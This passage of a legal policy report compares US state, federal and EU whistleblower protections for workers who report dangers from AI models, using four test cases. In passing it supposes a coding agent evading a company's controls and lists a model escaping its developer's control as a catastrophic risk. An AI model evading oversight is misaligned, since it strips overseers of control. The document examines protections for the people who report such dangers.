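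The law also bars rules that let a frontier developer punish any employee for a report protected by the state's general whistleblower statute. This ban adds little protection for reports of AI-specific violations, because Connecticut does not require developers to produce safety plans, model evaluations or public transparency reports, according to Kilpatrick's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation*.

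### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has no whistleblower protections. The first version, introduced in March 2025, included them. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have protected employees who had reasonable cause to believe that a large developer's activities posed an "unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The protection applied "regardless of the employer's compliance with applicable law", so an employee could have reported a danger without alleging a violation.

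That draft covered more models and more workers than the Illinois act does. Under the draft, critical harm could come from a developer creating, using, storing or releasing "a frontier model", which plausibly included a competitor's model. A model that a company made by distillation could also count as a frontier model, even if its own training took little computing. Distillation means using a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

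The draft defined employees to include corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. Its rules also applied to the developer's contractors. Staff at an outside firm that tested a model could therefore have reported the danger to the developer or the attorney general, even though their own employer had not built the model. Neither the developer nor the testing firm could have retaliated against them. A court could have ordered a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, paid to the employee.

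The version of the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, archived in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), already had no section on employees. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025. Law firms and news sites disagree about when the section was removed. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes the removal to the amendments that Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places it in an earlier amendment, which the June 2025 text supports.

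The March 2026 amendments replaced most of the act with provisions modeled on SB 53 but left out SB 53's whistleblower chapter. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines catastrophic risk in terms of a frontier model and no longer counts distilled models separately. The act itself doesn't protect reports, so these definitions affect whistleblowers only by helping determine what counts as a violation. The act also preserves rights under existing law, which leaves employees with the state's general whistleblower statute.

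A separate bill in the New York State Senate would add whistleblower protections to the state's civil rights law, along with duties for developers and deployers and reporting rules for "high-risk" AI systems. It is meant to prevent uses of AI that infringe rights or deepen inequality, so what a system does would matter more than how much computing power was used to train it.

### General laws that protect reports of danger

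The Illinois Whistleblower Act and section 740 of New York's Labor Law both protect reports of a danger. Neither law limits this protection to particular products or technologies, so the danger can come from a frontier model, a small model or a machine with no AI in it.

Illinois's general law requires the employee to have a "good faith belief" that the employer's activity, policy or practice poses a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* requires that the employee "reasonably believes" there is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A good faith belief mainly has to be honest, while a reasonable belief must also have adequate grounds. The standard in Illinois's general law is therefore easier to meet than the one in its AI act, which requires reasonable cause.

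Neither general law requires a minimum number of deaths or a particular kind of incident. An employee who warns that a chatbot gives excellent advice on conventional explosives, or that it contributes to psychotic episodes, could qualify for protection if the evidence is specific enough. Those dangers fall outside the categories listed in the AI laws of California, Illinois and Connecticut.

The general laws also protect more people. Section 740 applies to any employer with at least one employee. It covers former employees and individual contractors, and the report need not fall within the worker's job duties. A New York programmer who sees a competitor's coding agent evade the company's controls doesn't have to show that handling safety incidents is part of their job. Section 740 also protects workers who object to a dangerous practice or refuse to take part in it, such as an engineer who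 refuses to connect an unsafe model to a company's systems.

New York protects a report to a public body, which includes legislators, courts, regulators and the police, only if the worker first makes a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor and gives the employer a reasonable chance to correct the problem. The worker need not do this if there is an imminent and serious danger, likely concealment of evidence, danger to a child or a risk of physical harm, or if the supervisor already knows and will not act.

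Illinois protects reports to a government or law enforcement agency without requiring the employee to notify the employer first. It also protects reports to the employer's supervisors, officers and board members, and to a supervisor at "an organization that has a contractual relationship with the employer". That last group could include the company that built the model, if the employer hosts or rents it under a contract. SB 53's whistleblower chapter does not protect such reports. The Illinois clause seems to require that the employer also learn of the disclosure, but it is awkwardly written, and a court might disagree about who has to inform the employer.

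Workers who suffer retaliation in New York have two years to sue, and either side can ask for a jury. A court can order the employer to reinstate the worker and to pay lost wages, legal fees and a civil penalty of up to $10,000. It can also award punitive damages if the employer acted willfully, maliciously or wantonly. Section 740 has no clause about gag contracts.

Illinois's AI act prohibits a frontier developer from entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report protected under the Whistleblower Act. This prohibition covers reports about smaller models, even though the AI act's own protection for reporting dangers does not.

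Both general laws cover a danger only if it comes from an activity, policy or practice *of the employer*. The employer must be doing something dangerous with the model, but need not have built it. Suppose a hospital buys a model to recommend drug doses, and a nurse reports that it often recommends dangerous ones. The hospital's use of the model is its own practice, so the nurse could qualify for protection in either state. SB 53 and the Illinois AI act would not cover the same complaint as a report of danger, because the hospital is not a frontier developer.

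### The four test cases

The table applies the Illinois and New York laws to the four cases. In each case, an employee reports a danger and nobody has broken a law. The table assumes that the New York employee has followed the notice rule or qualifies for one of its exceptions. The RAISE Act is not in the table because it protects none of these reports.

| Case | Illinois AI act | Illinois Whistleblower Act | New York section 740 |
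|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A's employee reports on A's frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. A's employee reports on A's smaller model | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3. A's employee reports on B's model, which A hosts or uses | Yes, if B's model is above the threshold and A's hosting or use contributes to the danger | Yes, if A's hosting or use poses the danger | Yes, if A's hosting or use poses the danger |
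| 4. D's employee reports on B's model | No | Yes, if D's own use poses the danger | Yes, if D's own use poses the danger |

In Case 1, the New York employee may be able to go directly to a regulator. If the supervisors have seen the test results and A still plans to release the model, the employee can reasonably believe that the supervisors know about the danger and will not correct it.

Illinois's choice of "frontier" matters most in Case 2, where its AI act does not protect the report but SB 53, as worded, would. The Illinois employee can still rely on the Whistleblower Act, which has no size threshold and does not require the employee to work on safety incidents. The AI act's narrower definition may make little practical difference to an employee who has been fired, because the act provides no clear remedy for retaliation.

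Case 4 depends on how D uses the model. If a bank's customer service chatbot will guide any customer through making a nerve agent, the bank's own practice arguably poses the danger. The bank could reply that customers can get the same help from B directly, and a court would have to decide whether the chatbot adds a *substantial* danger of its own. If the chatbot blocks such requests and the employee reports a concern about what B's other customers might do, the report is probably unprotected in both states.

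The two states differ more sharply if B has broken the law. Suppose the bank employee learns that B concealed a critical safety incident that it had to report. In Illinois, the new clause in the Whistleblower Act protects good-faith reports of "any violation" of the AI act, whoever committed it. In New York, section 740 covers only violations by the employee's own employer. The bank could therefore fire the employee for reporting B without breaching section 740, unless the bank's own conduct was also illegal or dangerous.

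## Which AI systems would bills in the US Congress cover?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, pending in Congress since May 2025, would protect reports about almost any AI system, whoever built it. It would apply to nearly every private employer, so staff at a bank or hospital could use it as well as staff at an AI developer. Most of the AI bills that drew attention in late 2026 focus on frontier models, and it is unclear whether several of them protect whistleblowers. Some proposals would also override state laws, which could weaken protections that workers already have.

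### Any employer and almost any AI

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) defines an employer as any person engaged in commerce, or in an activity affecting commerce, who pays someone for work. The bill sets no minimum revenue or number of staff, and the employer doesn't have to develop AI. It protects current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their duties. A contractor who tests models could qualify, and so could a programmer with no responsibility for safety, though California's SB 53 covers neither.

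The bill protects reports about an "AI security vulnerability", which is a lapse that could let someone steal an advanced system, and reports about an "AI violation". Despite its name, an AI violation need not break any law. The term covers:

- any violation of federal law related to, or committed during, the "development, deployment, or use of artificial intelligence" (the violation ground);
- any "failure to appropriately respond" when AI may pose a substantial and specific danger to national security or to the public's health or safety, whether someone is developing, deploying or using it (the danger ground).

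Neither ground has a compute threshold or a minimum number of deaths, and neither requires the employer to have built the system. SB 53 also refers to the "use" of a model, but a court could read that as a developer's use of its own models. That reading makes little sense for the federal bill, because most of the employers it would bind have no models of their own.

The bill defines artificial intelligence through a list of overlapping descriptions, which covers neural networks, software agents, robots and "a set of techniques, including machine learning" designed to approximate a cognitive task. A program that can only read X-rays would qualify, although it is not a foundation model under California law. The bill also doesn't limit warnings to particular kinds of harm. An employee could warn that a chatbot gives useful advice on conventional explosives, or that it contributes to psychotic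 episodes, if the evidence shows a substantial and specific danger.

LawAI considers the protection for reports of danger the bill's most important feature, because it fills a significant gap in existing law. The protection for reports of violations also matters for third-party models. Suppose a cloud engineer discovers that a customer is using a competitor's model, hosted on the employer's servers, to break into other companies' computers. SB 53's protection for reports of danger does not cover this attack, because a person is directing it. But the customer is probably committing a federal crime, and the federal bill covers any federal violation related to the use of AI, whoever commits it.

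The engineer could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general or a member of Congress. The engineer could also report to supervisors and colleagues with the power to address the problem, but not to journalists or the competitor that built the model.

### Security lapses

The bill's security provision covers fewer systems. It applies only to "emerging artificial intelligence technology", meaning a system whose performance, complexity or autonomy matches or exceeds what people generally consider state of the art at the time of the lapse. The employee does not have to show any danger to the public.

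Unlike with a fixed compute threshold, a model can drop out of this class as newer ones overtake it. If an engineer found a competitor's newest model on a poorly guarded server, reporting it would count as reporting a security vulnerability. Three years later, reporting the same lapse with the same model might not count, and the engineer would need to use the danger ground instead, perhaps by arguing that the company had ignored a risk to national security.

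The moving standard is easier for outsiders to apply in one respect, because an engineer can compare a model with its rivals using published test results but often can't find out how much computation its training took. The standard could also cover a small model that leads a specialized field, such as protein design, because the definition does not require general ability. People will disagree about which models are "comparable" to the best, but the bill protects an employee who reasonably believes that a lapse qualifies.

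The provision is most useful to people who work where the weights are stored, whether their employer built the model or only hosts it. A bank that uses a model through an API does not hold the weights, so a breach of the bank's systems would rarely let an intruder acquire the model. The provision also fits open-weight models poorly, since anyone can download them without exploiting a security lapse.

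### AI inside ordinary products

Most of the bill's definition of AI depends on another defined term, "artificial system". That term excludes "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded", and the bill gives a word processor and a map navigation system as examples. An employer could argue that this exclusion covers many of the AI tools office workers use.

Suppose a law firm's word processor has an assistant that drafts text using another company's large model. An employee finds that the assistant will give a novice detailed help with making a nerve agent. The word processor is a common commercial product, so it is not an artificial system. But the exclusion applies to the product that contains the AI, and the model is separate software that may run on its developer's servers and answer requests from thousands of other products. A report about the model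 should therefore qualify even if a report about the word processor would not.

The employee can also argue that the firm is using artificial intelligence even if the product itself is excluded, because the assistant relies on machine learning. The entry for "a set of techniques, including machine learning" does not use the term "artificial system", so the exclusion doesn't directly limit it.

The firm could reply that nearly all embedded AI relies on such techniques, so this argument would leave the exclusion with no effect. Courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless. However, the exclusion would still keep ordinary products out of the security provision, even if the other grounds covered them, because emerging AI technology has to be an "artificial system".

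An employee's case is strongest when the fault is in the underlying model and weaker when it is in the product, for example when a navigation app sends drivers onto a closed bridge. The exclusion should not cover a standalone chatbot, however popular it becomes, because the AI is the product rather than a component of it.

The definition that contains this exclusion also mentions AI built into an "agency business process", which suggests that the drafters borrowed it from a law about government agencies. An agency that must list its AI systems has good reason to leave out word processors, but that reason has little to do with whether an employer should be able to fire someone for reporting a danger.

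### Whose failure to respond counts?

For a report to qualify on the ground of danger, the employee must also reasonably believe that there has been a "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger. The bill doesn't specify whose failure that must be.

Suppose a bank learns that the model behind its customer service chatbot can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The bank blocks such requests in its chatbot and warns the developer, which keeps selling the model unchanged. A bank employee reports this to a regulator. The bank cannot punish the employee if the law protects reports about the developer's failure, but the employee may be unprotected if it covers only the employer's failures, because the bank responded sensibly.

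The text favors the employee. It refers to "any violation" of federal law and "any failure" without specifying whose, and the drafters used the word "employer" where they wanted to refer to the employer.

A court would probably count a failure by either the bank or its supplier. The bank's best counterargument is that the rule on internal reports protects a report to a colleague who has authority to "investigate, discover, or terminate the misconduct", which suggests misconduct inside the company. But the rule also covers a colleague who can take "any other action to address the misconduct", and a bank can address a supplier's failure by complaining or changing suppliers. The rules on reports to regulators and Congress contain no similar language about the recipient's authority.

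Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, recommend deleting the requirement. Their analysis comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. They argue that no comparable federal statute makes a whistleblower establish both a danger and an inadequate response. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so years of litigation might follow, and an employer could claim that a cosmetic measure was a response.

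Calling this a double burden of proof slightly overstates it, because the employee needs only a reasonable belief on each point. Still, the second belief, that someone failed to respond to the danger, can be hard to support when another company built the model. A tester at the developer often knows what managers decided to do about a dangerous result, but an employee at a bank that uses the model seldom knows whether the developer is already working on a fix. Someone who reports a danger immediately may also have no failure to point to, since nobody has had time to respond.

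Deleting the phrase would let an employee report a substantial and specific danger from the development, deployment or use of AI without first working out which company should have dealt with it.

### The developer's trade secrets

Even if the bill stopped an employer from retaliating, it might not stop the company that built the model from suing the employee. This is a particular problem for employees who host or test another company's model, since they may see that company's confidential documents or have access to its model weights.

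The bill forbids contracts that waive an employee's rights. A cloud company therefore could not justify firing an engineer by pointing to a confidentiality agreement with its supplier. But the bill's ban on retaliation covers the terms of a person's work, which do not obviously include a supplier's lawsuit for theft of trade secrets.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act's immunity for confidential reports to officials covers only suspected violations of law. The new bill would make a failure to respond to a danger an "AI violation", but it is unclear whether that would count as a violation of law for the purpose of immunity. An employer might raise the same question to contest the bill's own protection, which covers only a "lawful act" of reporting. Congress could resolve this by extending the immunity to every report that the bill protects.

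A customer's employee usually has less to worry about, because a report that describes only how a chatbot answers ordinary questions is unlikely to reveal many of the developer's secrets.

### Outside evaluators

AI developers sometimes let independent organizations test a model before release. The testers may learn more about its dangers than most of the developer's own staff, even though their employer neither built nor deployed the model.

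Gitau and colleagues write that an evaluator might discover that the developer published only the favorable results, designed a test in a way that predictably understated the model's abilities, misled regulators, or released the model despite serious warnings. Many evaluators work under a partnership between their organization and the developer, and the developer does not pay them. Gitau and colleagues conclude that, on a plain reading, the bill does not protect these evaluators from the developer.

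The bill does protect them from their own employer. Suppose company E tests a model for company A, and a researcher at E tells a federal agency that A is ignoring a dangerous result. E could not fire the researcher for the report, because E is an employer engaged in commerce and the report concerns a danger from AI. E might otherwise have a reason to do so, since it may depend on A for access and might want to show that it can keep A's confidences.

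A itself could retaliate in other ways, such as by refusing to work with the researcher again, asking E to take the researcher off the project, or cutting off E's access to its model. The bill's text gives some basis for applying it to A. A is an "employer" because it pays its own workers, and the bill bars employers from "directly or indirectly" blacklisting a covered individual. The definition of a covered individual includes any employee and does not require that the person work for the company that retaliates. A court might therefore protect a researcher whom E fired because A demanded it. But the bill covers only discrimination in the terms and conditions of a person's work, and cutting off E's access to a model may not affect those terms.

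The proposed amendment would protect any person, including an organization, to whom an employer has given access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. It would also expand the definition of an employer to include an entity that can influence a protected person's work for the developer under a written contract, whether or not it pays them. Gitau and colleagues cite existing laws that protect employees of contractors, including the whistleblower provision that the Supreme Court interpreted in *Lawson v. FMR*.

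The amendment would help people besides professional evaluators. A bank that tries out an unreleased model under a written agreement would have access to a non-public system, so its staff could gain protection against the developer as well as against the bank. New customers would not get this extra protection once the developer releases the model to everyone, and neither would independent researchers who test public models through ordinary accounts.

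The bill's remedies would also need revising. Reinstatement and double back pay suit an employee who has lost a job, but they do little for an outside organization that has lost access to a model. The amendment would let evaluators go directly to federal court, and the bill already allows "any other appropriate remedy", so a judge might order the developer to restore access. The bill would be clearer if it expressly allowed such an order.

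### Other proposed amendments

Another amendment would extend the bill's protection to employees who report violations of state AI laws. As introduced, the only violations the bill covers are those of federal law, so an employee who reports a breach of SB 53's transparency rules would have to rely on state protection unless the facts also revealed a federal violation or a danger. The amendment would make less difference to reports about third-party models, because most duties in the state frontier laws apply to a developer's own models.

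Gitau and colleagues would also protect workers who refuse an order they reasonably believe would violate federal law or a state AI law. An engineer could refuse to connect a competitor's model to a company's systems if the connection would be illegal, but not if it would only be dangerous. New York's general whistleblower law also protects employees who refuse to take part in certain dangerous practices.

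Several of their other proposals would strengthen protection without changing which models it covers. If an employer punished someone within 90 days of a report, a court would presume retaliation unless the employer showed otherwise. Remedies would expressly include lost equity. Employees could go public and keep their protection if official channels had failed or the danger was imminent and serious.

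### Where the bill stands

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill as S. 1792 on May 15, 2025, with five cosponsors from both parties. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Congress.wiki's unofficial tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists no progress after May 15. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu lead the House version, H.R. 3460 (MeriTalk named them as sponsors before its introduction).

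In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues, who thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the defense bill on December 8. Its announcement does not list the amendments that the negotiators kept, so it is unclear from the announcement whether the text includes the whistleblower amendment.

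Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, but the process starts again.

### The frontier AI bills

Public pressure for AI legislation grew in 2026, but it did not always center on whistleblower protection. In June 2025, more than 20 public interest groups had urged Congress to pass the whistleblower bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition called for a federal framework with, at minimum, binding safety standards, independent audits and respect for stronger state laws. The coalition mentioned whistleblower protections only among other measures that deserved attention.

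The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from the summer of 2026, combines rules for frontier developers with many other proposals. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* lists the draft's whistleblower protections among the provisions taken from earlier bipartisan bills. Sayidali and colleagues describe these protections and Grassley's proposals as a substantial step forward, though they praise the draft only "to an extent".

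Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan turned the frontier part of that draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced with four colleagues in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The bill does not appear to include the draft's whistleblower protections. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes nine sections, none of which is about whistleblowers.

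The July bill uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. It would require frontier developers to report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess how they manage catastrophic risk. If that organization decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the government within 72 hours.

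The organization has the duty to make that referral, which doesn't necessarily help an individual evaluator. If an evaluator believes a model is dangerous but their managers disagree, perhaps because they want to keep the developer as a client, the organization would make no referral. An evaluator who went to the government alone would need protection from another law.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2 (Targeted News Service), and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act around the same time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these proposals with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before a developer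 releases an advanced model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve.

The comparison does not discuss whistleblowers, and the sponsors' earlier announcement of SAFE, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), does not mention them. Summaries leave out many provisions, so the three bills may still contain protections.

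Even if none of these bills has a whistleblower clause, the choice of evaluators could affect whether those who report a danger are protected. SAFE's evaluators would work for the government, so most of them could rely on the existing protection for federal employees who report a danger. MONITOR and FRONTIER use private organizations, whose staff generally do not have that protection.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which *Politico* published in October. It would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Outside evaluators would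 have to report such a risk within 72 hours. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It is unclear whether Anthropic's draft protects whistleblowers.

A frontier bill with no whistleblower clause could still give employees more to report. If Congress passed both the whistleblower bill and the July version of FRONTIER, a developer that concealed a serious incident would violate federal law in connection with AI. The whistleblower bill would then protect employees of any company who reported the violation, including a bank employee with evidence about a developer that supplies the bank. California's general whistleblower law would also protect many such reports, because it covers violations of both federal and state law.

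### Would the bills override state protections?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no clause that overrides, or preempts, state law, and none that expressly preserves it. An employer arguing that the bill preempts a state law would therefore usually have to show that the two conflict or that Congress meant only federal law to govern the subject. An employer can easily obey two bans on retaliation, so the bill would probably add to state protections rather than replace them.

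The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. Trahan's summary names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The listed subjects don't include retaliation, so SB 53's whistleblower chapter might survive even if its transparency chapter did not.

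In that case, an employee of a frontier developer in California could still report a danger, including one from a competitor's model that the employer hosts. But SB 53's protection for reporting violations would lose most of its value, since it depends on the transparency chapter. Illinois's new protection for reports of "any violation" of its AI act would shrink for the same reason. A developer might also argue that Congress meant to displace SB 53 as a whole, although the bill's focus on particular subjects makes that argument harder.

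The draft Great American AI Act would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). DLA Piper thinks this could displace three state laws on frontier developers. The draft exempts laws of general applicability, so the general whistleblower laws of California, Illinois and New York should remain in force. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but concluded that its override of state laws would make it harmful on balance.

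By December, the newer bills had moved away from this approach. Hashim and colleagues report that SAFE, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act leave stronger state laws in place. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, but after safety advocates criticized it, the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

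| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | AI covered | Whistleblower protection | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | In committee; also offered as a defense bill amendment | Almost any AI, but only state-of-the-art systems for security lapses | Yes | No override clause |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Mainly frontier models in its safety rules | Yes | Three-year override of laws on model development |
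| FRONTIER Act, July version | Introduced, since revised | Models above 10^26 operations | None in the sponsor's summary | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed by Trahan | Frontier models | Unclear | Keeps stronger state laws |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier models | Unclear | Keeps stronger state laws |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | Advanced models | Unclear | Keeps stronger state laws |
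| Anthropic's draft | Circulated in Congress, under revision | Frontier models | Unclear | Overrides some state laws |

### The four test cases

The table applies the danger ground of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to the four cases. The first column gives the answers if any company's failure to respond counts, and the second if only the employer's failure counts. The third gives the answers if the requirement of a failure to respond is deleted, as Gitau and colleagues propose.

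| Case | Any company's failure counts | Only the employer's failure counts | No failure required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A's employee reports on A's frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. A's employee reports on A's smaller model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. A's employee reports on B's model, which A hosts or uses | Yes, if A or B has failed to respond | Yes, if A has failed to respond | Yes |
| 4. D's employee reports on B's model | Yes, if B or D has failed to respond | Yes, if D has failed to respond | Yes |

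In Cases 1 and 2, A knows what its tests showed and plans to release the model anyway. The employee can reasonably believe that this is an inappropriate response, whatever the model's size.

In Case 3, the employee would qualify for protection more easily under the federal bill than under SB 53, which requires A's own activities to contribute to the danger. The federal bill could protect a report about B's model even if A uses the model only to summarize documents, because the danger comes from B's deployment of AI and the bill does not require A to contribute to it.

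In Case 4, the federal bill differs even more from state law, because SB 53 does not bind D, the bank, and the general laws of Illinois and New York cover only dangers from D's own conduct. Under the federal bill, D's employee could report a danger that B's model poses to people who have no connection with D, as long as B has failed to respond. But if a court counted only the employer's failure to respond, D could still punish the employee for reporting B if it had dealt sensibly with its own chatbot.

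## Which models do European and British rules cover?

In the European Union, workers who report a breach of the AI Act have had legal protection from retaliation since August 2, 2026, whichever company built the model. But the report must concern a breach of EU law, so a worker who reports only a danger may have no protection. British law protects reports of danger as well as reports of legal breaches. It does not mention specific technologies, and the company responsible for the danger need not be the worker's employer.

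### The AI Act and the Whistleblower Directive

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the EU's general Whistleblower Directive to people who report infringements of the Act, which has no whistleblower code of its own. A directive tells member states what their own laws must achieve, so a fired employee normally sues under national law, which may be more generous than the Directive. Some countries' whistleblower laws may list the EU acts they cover, and these countries may need to add the AI Act. Until they do, an employee could cite Article 87, but a court would have to decide how much it helps against a private employer.

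The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) protects employees, the self-employed, shareholders, volunteers, trainees and people who work for a company's contractors or suppliers. It also protects former workers and job applicants. Protection doesn't depend on a person's duties, so it can cover a programmer with no role in safety or an outside tester, neither of whom SB 53's danger ground protects.

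The Directive expressly covers breaches in the worker's own organization and in others that the worker has dealt with on the job. A cloud engineer who deals with the developer of a hosted model can therefore report that developer. The worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the Directive covers it. The Directive also covers reasonable suspicions and breaches that are very likely to happen, so an employee does not have to wait for a model's release before reporting.

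Workers can report inside their organization or go straight to a public authority. They can also go to the press in some cases, such as when official channels have failed to act or the public faces an imminent danger. The Directive also lets a company open its internal channel to its suppliers' staff. If a cloud company hosts a model for the developer, the cloud company's engineers might be able to use the developer's channel and keep their protection. A bank that buys access to the model is a customer, not a supplier, so its staff have a weaker claim to use that channel.

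The Directive also covers lawsuits from the company that built the model, whereas the US federal bill is unclear about them. A worker is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. If the report also meets the Directive's conditions, they are not liable for revealing a trade secret either. This protection applies to claims by a supplier as well as by the employer.

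The Directive's protective measures also extend, where relevant, to organizations that a whistleblower works for, which can include outside evaluators. If a researcher at a testing company reports an AI developer to the authorities, and the developer retaliates by canceling the testing company's contract, both the researcher and the testing company could have a claim.

### When protection began

The AI Act took effect in stages, with a general starting date of August 2, 2026. In July 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept that date but postponed the main duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The general date applies to Article 87 because the amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*,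 has no separate date for the chapter that contains it.

The European Commission had given the same date when it opened a reporting channel in November 2025. It warned that until that date, the Directive's protection would not automatically extend to reports of AI Act infringements, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The AI Whistleblower Initiative disagreed, arguing in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the AI Act is a product safety law and that the Directive already covered product safety. The argument could still matter to someone who lost a job over a report made before that date.

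The Omnibus affects whistleblowers mainly by delaying some of the duties that companies can breach. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the high-risk rules start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. From December 2, 2027, a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants must have competent people oversee the system. An employee who reports in 2026 that nobody oversees it would need to identify a breach of another law, such as the EU's data protection rules.

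### Duties of providers and deployers

The AI Act places duties mainly on providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system in its work. The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is the finished tool that people use and may run on another company's model. A bank that builds a customer service chatbot on a rented model may therefore be the chatbot's provider and deployer without being the model's provider.

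Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned providers from marketing a system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the provider has taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. An employee can, for example, report a company for breaching this ban if it sells an image generator without safeguards after its tests show that ordinary prompts produce such images.

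A call center, for example, could breach the Act as a deployer by using software bought from another company to infer its staff's emotions from their voices. The Act has banned this use in workplaces since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. An employee can report the breach even though the call center didn't build the software.

A deployer's employee can also report the provider. Suppose an advertising agency rents the image generator to make pictures of furniture, and a designer discovers that it has no safeguards. According to the Omnibus's explanatory text, the agency may lawfully use such a generator for other purposes. But the provider is still breaking the law, and the designer can report the provider if the two have been in contact through the designer's work, even if the agency does not contribute to the harm. In this respect the Directive protects more reports about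 third-party models than SB 53's danger ground, which requires the danger to come from the employer's own activities.

### Dangers that break no law

Article 87 covers only infringements of the AI Act. The Directive itself covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, public health, consumer protection, privacy and network security. It also counts lawful conduct as a breach if the conduct defeats the purpose of one of these rules. A grave danger that involves no such breach falls outside the Directive, although a member state can choose to protect more.

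Under the AI Act, a company that fails to address a danger from one of the largest models is often breaking the law. Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission's AI Office can exempt a model above the Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations or include one below it, according to METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. An employee who learns that a company plans to release a model with systemic risk without dealing with a catastrophic risk can report a likely breach of the duty to mitigate it.

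Providers of smaller general-purpose models have no equivalent duty. They mostly have to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, and comply with copyright rules. A provider might meet all of those requirements even if its small model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent.

Coverage also depends on the kind of danger. The EU's code of practice for these providers names four systemic risks, which METR lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. A report that a chatbot gives excellent advice on conventional explosives doesn't clearly fit any of them, though providers must also consider other systemic risks. A report that a chatbot fosters emotional dependence is more likely to be covered if the employee can link it to manipulation.

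The Act also excludes AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An employee who reports a dangerous experiment with such a model would need to rely on another law. A commercial developer could not use this exemption for a model it plans to sell.

### The Code of Practice

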